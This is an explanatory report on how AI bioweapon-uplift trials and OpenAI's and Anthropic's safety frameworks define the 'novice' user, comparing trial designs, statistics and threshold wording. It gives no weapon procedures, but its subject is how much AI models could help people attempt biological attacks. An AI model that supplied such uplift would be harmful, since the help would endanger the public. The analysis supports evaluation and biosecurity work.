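# Who Counts as a Novice in Studies and Safety Frameworks on AI and Biological Weapons

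## What uplift studies measure and why the user's background matters

In AI safety, "novice" is the usual word for a person without specialist training in biology who might turn to an AI system for help making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. Several of these thresholds depend on whether a model could help a novice. Researchers also run trials that give novices a biology task and measure how much AI helps. The AI systems in both cases are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

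Safety frameworks and trials use the word "novice" without a shared definition. Researchers have applied it, or a near equivalent such as "naïve", to programmers, biology undergraduates, people with a background in philosophy and employees of a nuclear weapons laboratory. A result from one of these groups may not hold for another.

### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet or other existing tools alone. To measure it, researchers give some participants access to an AI system, give a control group everything except the AI, set everyone the same task and compare the scores. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and describe the method as a randomized controlled trial or something close to it. Researchers assign access to the AI at random, so the two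 groups should differ on average in nothing else. People can already learn a good deal of biology with a search engine, so without a control group researchers would credit the AI with what participants could have found anyway.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, divided into two groups. Both groups could search the web, read papers and watch videos, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow from virus research, using harmless materials. Staff judged whether each sample met the criterion for success without knowing which group it came from. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, but 4 of its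 76 members later reported occasional use.

Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some uplift studies find no improvement. The term's meaning also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it only for harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human user.

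A trial can miss uplift if the task is too easy or too hard for the participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Within two attempts, four of the five with AI completed the procedure, as did three of the five without it. The researchers had helped people who got stuck, and they concluded that the procedure was too easy. When most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to make a difference. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the task was too hard. They had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence of tasks, but only 5 of 76 and 4 of 77 did, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A task that is too hard for laypeople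 may be routine for biology students, so the choice of participants partly determines whether a trial can detect uplift.

### Three ways to state the result

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task with AI and 20 succeed, while 100 people attempt it without AI and 10 succeed. There are three common ways to express the gap:

- The **absolute difference** is one success rate minus the other: 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points.
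- The **risk ratio** is one success rate divided by the other: 20% ÷ 10% = 2. ("Risk" is a word from medicine and here just means the chance of success.)
- The **odds ratio** compares successes with failures in each group. The odds are 20 to 80 with AI (0.25) and 10 to 90 without (about 0.11), and 0.25 ÷ 0.11 gives about 2.25.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare, but they diverge when it is common. If 60 of 100 people succeeded with AI and 30 of 100 without it, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the odds ratio would be 3.5 and the absolute difference would be 30 percentage points.

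Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, a prominent figure in this field. That number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the risk ratio is nearer three and a half and the absolute difference is about 12 points. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could miss that novices with AI were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

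The uncertainty around an estimate matters as much as the measure. For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues give a risk ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI users completing it anywhere from about a quarter as often as the control group to more than two and a half times as often. A number alone also doesn't settle whether an effect is big enough to worry about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for a threshold that refers to "material uplift" and to controlled trials but gives no figure for what counts as material.

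### Laboratory work and computer work

Participants in a wet-lab study, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, carry out physical laboratory work. In a computer-based (*in silico*) study, they answer questions, write plans or write code. Zhang and colleagues ran a computer-based study with eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours.

The main reason to measure what people can do in the lab separately from what they know is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that is hard to pass on in text. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy is an example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, borrows three categories of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. "Weak" tacit knowledge is what people could write down but usually do not,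 "somatic" is bodily skill, and "communal" comes only from working among people who already have it. A text chatbot seems best able to supply the weak kind. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore distinguish "real uplift", a rise in what a person can do at the bench, from a rise in what the person knows. While preparing their pilot, they watched a chatbot tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. In the larger trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

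Researchers disagree about how high a barrier tacit knowledge presents. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to find cell culture difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the control group managed it with the internet alone. Very few participants in either group completed the whole core sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a later analysis that argues the barrier is overstated. The trial data are consistent with a barrier that varies considerably by task. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work, since a person can gain a lot on one and little on the other.

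### Who gets called a novice

Four groups turn up under the label, and researchers measure them against a fifth, the specialist.

| Group | Training | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | No scientific or technical training | Concepts, vocabulary and laboratory practice |
| Person with a basic technical background | Some technical education, such as an engineering degree | Specialist biology and laboratory practice |
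| Biology undergraduate | Studying for, or holding, a first degree in a biological field | Often, much time in a laboratory |
| Scientist from another field | A doctorate or equivalent research training outside the specialty the task needs | The specialty itself, and sometimes any laboratory practice in biology |
| Specialist | Training and practice in the specialty the task needs, such as virology | (the standard of comparison) |

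The definition of an expert also varies. Zhang describes a typology by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, in which novices have a general education, "sub-experts" have advanced knowledge of a discipline but no practical experience of weapons development, and experts have both. A virologist who has only done public health research is a sub-expert under this typology, but would serve as the expert in an uplift study.

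Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may help the groups in different ways. People with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers. Scientists from neighbouring fields may use AI to work in an unfamiliar discipline, and specialists may mostly gain speed and breadth. The review presents this as a possibility, not a finding. If it is roughly right, the average result for a mixed group of "novices" might not describe anyone in it. Paskov and colleagues treat any mismatch between the people a study recruits and the people a decision concerns as a threat to external validity, meaning whether a result holds beyond the people tested.

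### Expertise has several dimensions

The table ranks people by training, but practical experience and knowledge of biology also matter. A physicist with a doctorate who has never held a pipette can read a research paper critically, plan an experiment and very likely write code. A laboratory technician without a degree who has kept cells alive every working day for ten years may never have designed an experiment, but can do by habit things that the physicist would get wrong several times first. The physicist has more formal education, the technician has more hands-on practice, and which of them knows more biology depends on what each has read, so either could be the better user of a chatbot.

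Real participants show the same unevenness. The Los Alamos employees resemble the physicist, though the word "employee" also covers people who aren't scientists. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, half the participants came from biological fields, yet 84% of all participants scored between 0 and 10 on a 30-point survey of biology experience. At least a third of all participants therefore had a biological field of study but very little experience.

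Zhang's taxonomy is meant to address this by describing an attacker with six attributes that can vary separately. One is skill with AI, which ranges from typing prompts into an existing chatbot to altering a model's internals. Another is prior knowledge of the domain, but this attribute puts book knowledge and practical skill on a single scale. People who can plan an approach rank one level below people who can carry out work and fix problems unaided. The technician can carry out work and fix problems unaided but may not be able to plan an approach, so she has no obvious place on the scale.

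Skill with AI deserves particular care because a biology novice may have experience with AI. Some of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues recruited had tested language models and written prompts before. Even so, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so participants were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, which would reveal such losses. It is less clear what would make someone a better user. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but some members of the AI group then hardly used the models while others used them heavily. Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, although quantity of use is a poor measure of skill. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper says researchers should specify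 participants' familiarity with AI as well as their expertise in the task.

### Money, time and teammates

Sources also mix a person's circumstances with their expertise. The remaining four attributes in Zhang's taxonomy are circumstances: money, time, organisation and existing infrastructure such as laboratory access. These too can vary independently of knowledge. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money and few facilities but good knowledge of the subject and plenty of time.

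Trials fix these circumstances for their participants, sometimes generously. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so their participants did not have to buy materials or set it up. These were novices working with professional facilities, and they had up to 156 hours. The Los Alamos volunteers expected a task of about three days. The two trials differ most in whether participants could get help from other people. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging to prevent it, whereas at Los Alamos a specialist stepped in when a volunteer was stuck. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one that used "cells" instead of individuals as its unit, with 15 cells taking part.

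Having teammates complicates the definition of a novice more than having money or time does. The physicist and the technician might each pass as a novice under some definition, but together they have most of what either lacks. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that lone actors remain limited by their own expertise and by the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and turn better information into real capacity.

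### Why developers single out novices

Developers treat novices as a separate category in their frameworks because there are so many of them. Few people have trained and practised as virologists. Far more have a degree in science or engineering, and even more have no technical education. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard laboratory skill as one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons, because there is no scarce material for governments to control, as there is with nuclear technology. A tool that supplied the missing skill would increase the number of people capable of an attack, even if very few of them wanted to do harm.

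Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pool of people with access to enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is already growing. But their evidence is about knowledge and computer work, and the argument from numbers holds only if AI makes novices capable, not just better than they were. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested physical work with models from mid-2025, found no significant rise in completion.

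The risk depends on more than the number of people AI could help. Chan and colleagues point out that states and well-equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more in absolute terms. Some developers keep separate thresholds for experts and well-resourced teams. The number of novices depends on how a developer defines the term. People with a science or engineering degree are a minority of adults, and people with a biology degree are a small part of that minority.

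## How developers' thresholds define the novice

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a biological weapons threshold based on what a model could do for people with limited training, but they describe those people differently. OpenAI calls them novices and says their technical background must be "relevant". Anthropic doesn't use the word "novice" in its threshold and gives a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as its example. A software engineer with a computer science degree clearly fits Anthropic's description but might not fit OpenAI's. These two thresholds don't cover the whole industry, since Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have their own safety frameworks.

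### OpenAI's novice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines novices as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The company must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches High to the public.

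OpenAI gives no example of such a background, and the definition does not mention a degree, laboratory practice, money, time or teammates. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI describes the danger at High as more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors, which suggests that the novice it has in mind is not working for a government weapons programme. It also counts access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work among the capabilities it tracks, presumably because novices lack both.

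A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an "expert", a term OpenAI does not define, to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once someone has connected it to the right equipment, in which case no user's training matters.

OpenAI may soon change this wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, when the company announced that Astra had met that threshold, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 of the framework.

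### What "relevant" and "anyone" could mean

Read narrowly, "relevant" means a background in the weapon's own field, which is biology for a biological weapon and chemistry for a chemical one. A wider reading accepts either field for either weapon, because OpenAI puts both in a single category with a single threshold. The word could also include any technical skill that helps with part of the work, so engineers, who can run equipment, and programmers, who can analyse data, might count as novices too.

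The wide reading covers far more people than the narrow one, and the choice between them also affects which evidence is suitable. OpenAI gives priority to tests of biological capability and uses the results as an indicator for chemistry too. A chemistry student who has never studied biology may count as a novice under the definition, even though the tests used to decide whether a model has reached High are mostly about biology.

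"Anyone" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model must be able to help every person with a basic relevant background, or only that it must be able to help some of them. Scientists with doctorates also have that background, so under the second reading a model that could help only them might count as having reached High. Under the first reading it would not, because the least prepared person in the group sets the standard. The first reading fits the word "novice" better, but the definition in brackets sets a minimum level of training and no maximum.

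Journalists have described the group even more loosely. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift" as allowing people "with limited scientific knowledge" to create dangerous weapons. That description includes people with no technical background, whom OpenAI's definition excludes.

### How OpenAI's definition changed

An earlier version was more specific. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) had four risk levels, and three of them referred to the user's training:

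- At Medium, a model makes existing experts in related advanced fields better able to create a known threat.
- At High, it helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field (e.g., introductory undergraduate biology course)" to create a threat, or it enables an expert to develop a new one.
- At Critical, it enables anyone at all to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. As in the current version, a model that could do all the work itself would also be Critical.

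The example at High implied that little training was enough. A single introductory course is much less than a degree, and students may take one without ever working in a laboratory on their own. The example also suggested what OpenAI meant by "relevant", since the course was in biology. In 2025 the company dropped the example and replaced "basic training in a relevant field" with "a basic relevant technical background". Training in a field suggests a course of study, whereas people can get a technical background from a job or a hobby. The newer wording therefore allows for more ways of learning, but it is less clear about the knowledge required.

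OpenAI also removed laypeople from the thresholds. A model that could guide a layperson through the whole task would almost certainly still reach High, because it could guide a biology student through it too. But the change affects what OpenAI can do with such a model. Under the beta, a model that enabled anyone to create a known threat was Critical, and OpenAI had committed not to develop a model further if it was still Critical after safeguards. Under version 2, the same model would be High, so OpenAI can continue developing it with appropriate security and release it once it has adequate safeguards. Version 2 drops the beta's distinction between helping people with basic training, which the beta described as "a major increase in accessibility", and helping anyone, which it treated as extending access as far as it could go.

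The thresholds also no longer cover the help that experts might get with known weapons. OpenAI had placed this help at Medium because experts already had most of the knowledge and had reputations to lose. Version 2 has no Medium level, and its Critical threshold covers help to experts only when the threat is new.

### The same novice in a legal document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reuses the company's 2025 definition of a novice. The document explains how OpenAI intends to meet its obligations under several laws and codes, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons partly as lowering barriers for "malicious actors", without specifying their level of training. The novice appears only in the document's three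 tiers of model capabilities. Tier 2 repeats the definition from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and Tier 3 again refers to an undefined expert.

In OpenAI's example for Tier 2, a model gives information comparable to what a subject matter expert could provide in conversation, which a "non-specialist" would struggle to find online or in manuals, and helps the user work out what has gone wrong. But "non-specialist" is broader than "novice". A physicist with twenty years of research experience is a non-specialist in virology, though few people would call her a novice at science. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them. That suggests OpenAI regards help for experts with known weapons as a much smaller problem than help for novices.

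The scale of harm also differs. In the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Someone who could cause the smaller harm with help from AI might be far from able to cause the larger one, yet OpenAI uses the same definition of a novice for both. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in its main policy without adopting a legal definition.

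### Anthropic's STEM graduate

Anthropic (2023) specified no level of education or training when it set its first threshold for misuse. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company asked whether access to a model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. The company expected "non-state attackers" to be the first to benefit. The label covered hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, but not the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.

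Version 1.0 did suggest how to choose participants for a trial of a model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic might compare people with and without access to the model, recruiting those with "similar levels of expertise to real threat actors". The choice of participants would then depend on how much real attackers know instead of on a definition, but this requires a good estimate of that knowledge.

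The STEM graduate first appeared in version 2.0, in October 2024, when Anthropic asked whether individuals or groups "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" could get significant help from a model in making or acquiring CBRN weapons and deploying them. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post that quotes the policy's appendix, these attackers would have funding and up to a year, but "no initial specialized expertise". The word "initial" allows for learning. A software engineer with money and a year could take courses and practise laboratory techniques, and might no longer be much of a novice by the time of the attempt. By comparison, participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks.

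Anthropic chose this group because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company applied the same reasoning to security when it decided that its safeguards at this level did not need to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk.

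Anthropic's description of the user has hardly changed since 2024, but the rest of the threshold has. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the phrase about basic technical backgrounds but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest, uses the same phrase. Anthropic no longer says how much money or time these people have.

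Anthropic's example is a degree in any STEM subject, so the policy requires no biology. Mathematicians and software engineers fit the description as well as biologists do, although they would start with very different knowledge. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not specify whether a model has to help all of them. A model that could help a biology graduate make a known weapon, but could not help a computer science graduate, would probably meet the threshold as Anthropic words it, because it could help some individuals with undergraduate STEM degrees. It would not meet the threshold under a stricter reading, in which the model must help a typical STEM graduate.

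### Anthropic's well-resourced team

Anthropic has a higher threshold for more capable attackers, and has changed how it describes them several times. Version 2.1, in March 2025, introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In version 3.0, the company gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example, and was concerned with weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It revised the threshold again in version 3.3, in May 2026, and left it unchanged in 3.4.

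In the current wording, a model reaches this threshold if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The user is a "well-resourced team" that would otherwise need to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists worldwide. Its example of a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading institutions. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

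By this standard, a recent doctorate does not make someone an expert. The team already has these scientists, and the model supplies the expertise they lack. OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers new weapons, but it describes the user only as "an expert". If OpenAI counts someone with a recent doctorate as an expert, the two companies' top thresholds concern quite different people. OpenAI would be asking what a model adds to an expert's own abilities, while Anthropic would be asking whether a model can replace an expert the team doesn't have.

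### The definitions side by side

The table leaves out the routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold that do not involve a human user.

| Threshold | Term for the user | Example background | Is biology required? | Laboratory practice | Resources or team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta, High (helping people with basic training) | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Introductory undergraduate biology course | Biology or another relevant field | Not stated | Not stated |
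| OpenAI, 2023 beta, Critical (known weapons) | Anyone | None | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | "Novice" | None | Unclear, but the background must be "relevant" | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical (new weapons) | Expert | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Non-state attackers | None | No | Not stated | Excludes about ten groups with state-level resources |
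| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Undergraduate STEM degree | No | Not stated, but no specialised expertise at the start | Individuals or groups with funding and up to a year |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Undergraduate STEM degree | No | Not stated | Individuals or groups |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, new weapons | Well-resourced team | Support from recent PhDs | Not stated | Not stated | A team with millions of dollars |

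Neither company specifies how much laboratory practice the user has, despite the debate over tacit knowledge. An experienced laboratory technician without a degree has a relevant technical background in OpenAI's sense, but it is hard to say whether that background is still "basic". She lacks the degree that Anthropic mentions, but Anthropic gives it only as an example.

Anthropic explicitly includes groups, so a computer science graduate and a biology graduate working together would count. OpenAI's definition describes the background of a single person. It doesn't rule out a group of novices, but OpenAI doesn't say how to assess one.

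### Four people, tested against the definitions

Four hypothetical people show where the definitions differ. Each wants a model's help to make a known biological weapon. The first is a film graduate who last studied science at school. The second is a software engineer who has a computer science degree and has not studied biology since school. The third is a biology student who is halfway through a first degree and has attended some practical classes. The fourth is a chemist who has a doctorate but has never worked with living cells.

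Neither company's current definition covers the film graduate, because she has no technical background. OpenAI's 2023 beta would have covered her, but only at the Critical threshold, where the user could be anyone. If she had taken one introductory biology course, she would also have met the beta's description at the High threshold. That course might give her a "basic relevant technical background" under OpenAI's current definition, depending on how much OpenAI expects. It would probably make no difference under Anthropic's current policy, since one course is far less than a STEM degree. Anthropic's version 1.0 would have included her as a member of a terrorist group, whatever she had studied.

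The software engineer fits Anthropic's wording in every version since 2.0. Under OpenAI's beta, he would not have counted at High unless OpenAI regarded computing as a relevant field, which its example of a biology course suggests it did not. Under OpenAI's current definition, the answer depends entirely on what "relevant" means. He might use a model better than the other three, but neither company mentions skill with AI when describing users. If he had taught himself to program and had no degree, it would be less certain that he fits even Anthropic's wording.

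Both companies' definitions cover the biology student. She has taken the kind of course that OpenAI gave as an example in 2023, and her background is relevant on any reading of OpenAI's current definition. She doesn't yet have the degree that Anthropic gives as its example, but it would be odd to exclude her and include a mathematics graduate. Neither definition distinguishes her from a classmate who has spent three summers working in a virology laboratory, though the classmate could probably do much more.

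The chemist is the hardest case. She has more than a basic technical background, so neither company seems to have her in mind. Read literally, though, OpenAI's definition includes her, because it covers "anyone" with the basics and sets no upper limit. It is less clear whether chemistry is relevant to a biological weapon. For a chemical weapon, her background would certainly be relevant, but she might then be an expert. OpenAI's beta had the same overlap, because she could have counted both as an existing expert at Medium and as a person with basic training at High. Under Anthropic's version 2.0, her doctorate might count as "specialized expertise" for a chemical weapon but not for a biological one.

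The chemist also falls between Anthropic's two current thresholds. She has more training than a typical person with a basic technical background, and the higher threshold covers well-funded teams developing new weapons, whereas she is working alone on a known one. A model that could help scientists like her, but not a typical STEM graduate, might therefore reach neither threshold. Once a model can help people with basic technical backgrounds, Anthropic recommends that its developer present a convincing case that the model does not make a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely. That group would include the chemist, but the recommendation applies only after a model can help people with much less training than she has.

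These disagreements also affect whom researchers recruit to test the thresholds. A trial with biology students would test both companies' thresholds, while a trial with software engineers might test only Anthropic's. If the software engineers failed even with AI, Anthropic could not conclude that the model was safely below its threshold, because biology graduates also have undergraduate STEM degrees and might have succeeded.

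## How laboratory trials select their novices

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the people in their thresholds by technical background and do not mention laboratory practice. In the largest public laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues limited how much laboratory work participants could have done, but not how much biology they could have studied. A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory also selected people for their lack of laboratory experience, and the paper about it does not report their education.

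### The two-week rule

Hong and colleagues admitted adults to their trial if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture (growing animal cells), molecular cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA) or qPCR (measuring the amount of a genetic sequence). Participants also had to read English well enough to follow safety and technical documents and be free for all eight weeks. They could have any level of education. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether two weeks was the limit for each technique or for all of them together, but either limit would admit only people with very little practice.

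This rule divides people differently from the thresholds. The physicist who has never held a pipette and the chemist who has a doctorate but has never worked with living cells could have joined the trial, but not the technician who has spent ten years keeping cells alive. A biology student who had attended a few practical classes was probably eligible, while a classmate who had spent three summers in a virology laboratory almost certainly wasn't, even though both fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions.

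Recruitment narrowed the group further. The researchers advertised around Boston at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, and they paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Participants came in for four hours every weekday from late June to late August, which suited students on summer break better than people with full-time jobs. The average age was about 24 in the control group and 23 in the AI group.

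### The people who took part

Hong and colleagues describe 81% of the participants as undergraduates. That figure appears to count everyone without a bachelor's degree, because 124 of the 153 participants (also 81%) had not completed one. Most of the 124 had at least a year of college, but 22 had only a high school diploma or its equivalent. Another 22 participants held a bachelor's or master's degree, nobody reported a doctorate, and seven gave no answer. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says most participants were bachelor's students in STEM subjects.

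Half of the participants came from biological fields, 32% from other STEM fields, and 18% from the humanities or other disciplines. These figures put 82% in STEM, but the researchers count 134 people, or 88%, as STEM in a table of education data. They do not explain the difference.

On what Hong and colleagues call a survey of biology experience, 84% of participants scored between 0 and 10 out of 30. The total adds up five scores for experience with particular laboratory techniques, so a student who had passed several biology courses without touching any equipment could score zero. The median was 3 in the control group and 4 in the AI group, and about half of the average score came from pipetting (measuring and moving small amounts of liquid), which the two-week rule did not restrict. The participants were clearly novices in the laboratory, but the scale does not measure how much biology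 they knew.

The participants were also unusually good at reasoning. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the study averaged about 115, compared with a general population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Most people with as little laboratory practice would probably score lower.

### What the trial found

The novices had little help apart from the internet and, in one group, AI. For each task, Hong and colleagues stated a goal but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could make unlimited attempts during the sessions but were not allowed to study the subject at home. Everyone took the four-hour AI course before the researchers assigned groups, so even the control group learned how to write prompts. The AI group used mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus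 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed all three core tasks. The most promising result for AI was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and people who keep attending may differ from those who stop.

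So few people completed the core tasks that the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore likely but not certain, and a very large one is unlikely. The estimate applies to new participants from the same population, mostly students from around Boston.

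The trial had little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would succeed, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the AI would help.

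AI did help people get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. A novice who gets further before failing might succeed with more time, but eight weeks was too short to find out.

Part of the explanation may be that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. On one core task, the models frequently gave incorrect technical details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but did not ask for the correct ones more often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Like Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training cope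 better with such mistakes. If so, the same models might have helped experienced biologists more, but the two-week rule kept those biologists out of the trial.

### Whether prior experience changed the effect

The trial offers only a limited test of that idea. Hong and colleagues detected no difference in AI's effect between people with more and less biology experience, but they checked this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

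The trial's analysis divided the odds ratio for more experienced people by the odds ratio for less experienced people. A result of 1 would mean that AI helps both equally. For each standard deviation of extra experience (between four and five points on the 30-point scale), the ratio was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.36. The benefit of AI for people with that extra experience might therefore have been anywhere from about a third as large to about a third larger, so the trial couldn't show whether experience reduces or increases the benefit.

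The result does not prove that background is irrelevant, for two further reasons. The two-week rule had already removed almost everyone with substantial experience, so the researchers were comparing people with very little practice to people with slightly more. The test also measured background on the scale of laboratory techniques, not by field of study. Testing whether some university biology helps people gain more from AI would require comparing the half of participants from biological fields with everyone else, and the paper does not give results by field or degree.

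Across both groups, each standard deviation increase in reasoning test score was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.91), while prior biology experience made almost no difference (1.02). AI did not seem to help strong reasoners any more or less than others. If reasoning ability affects success this much, two groups with identical training could produce quite different results, yet neither company mentions reasoning ability in its threshold.

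### The sample compared with the thresholds

The participants' fields of study match the thresholds better than their levels of education do. The shares in the table overlap because each person has both a field and a level of education.

| Characteristic | Share of participants | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Any STEM field | 82% | The field in Anthropic's example, and a wide reading of OpenAI's "relevant" |
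| Biological field | 50% | A narrow reading of OpenAI's "relevant" for biological weapons |
| Humanities or another discipline | 18% | Probably neither company's definition |
| Bachelor's or master's degree in any subject | 14% | The level of education in Anthropic's example |
| Doctorate | None reported | The scientists who support the team in Anthropic's higher threshold |

At most 22 of the 153 participants had an undergraduate STEM degree, Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. A third-year engineering student might also count as having such a background, but a student who has just left high school is harder to include. The biology students fit OpenAI's definition more easily, if they had learned enough for their background to count as "basic".

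By chance, 15 of the 22 people with degrees were in the AI group and 7 were in the control group. The numbers are small, and the difference in education between the groups was not statistically significant. Still, if a degree helps with this kind of work, the imbalance would have favoured the AI group, which did no better on the main measure.

If students with almost no laboratory practice had completed the core tasks far more often with AI, Anthropic would have had good reason to think that the models could help at least some STEM graduates. The lack of a clear effect is weaker evidence that they cannot, because the trial excluded biology graduates who have spent months in a laboratory. It also included people from the humanities, whom both companies' definitions probably leave out. They would have lowered the average effect if AI helped them less than it helped the others.

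### Ten employees at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues applied an even stricter rule, recruiting ten volunteers with no experience of laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each had two attempts at a three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a protein.

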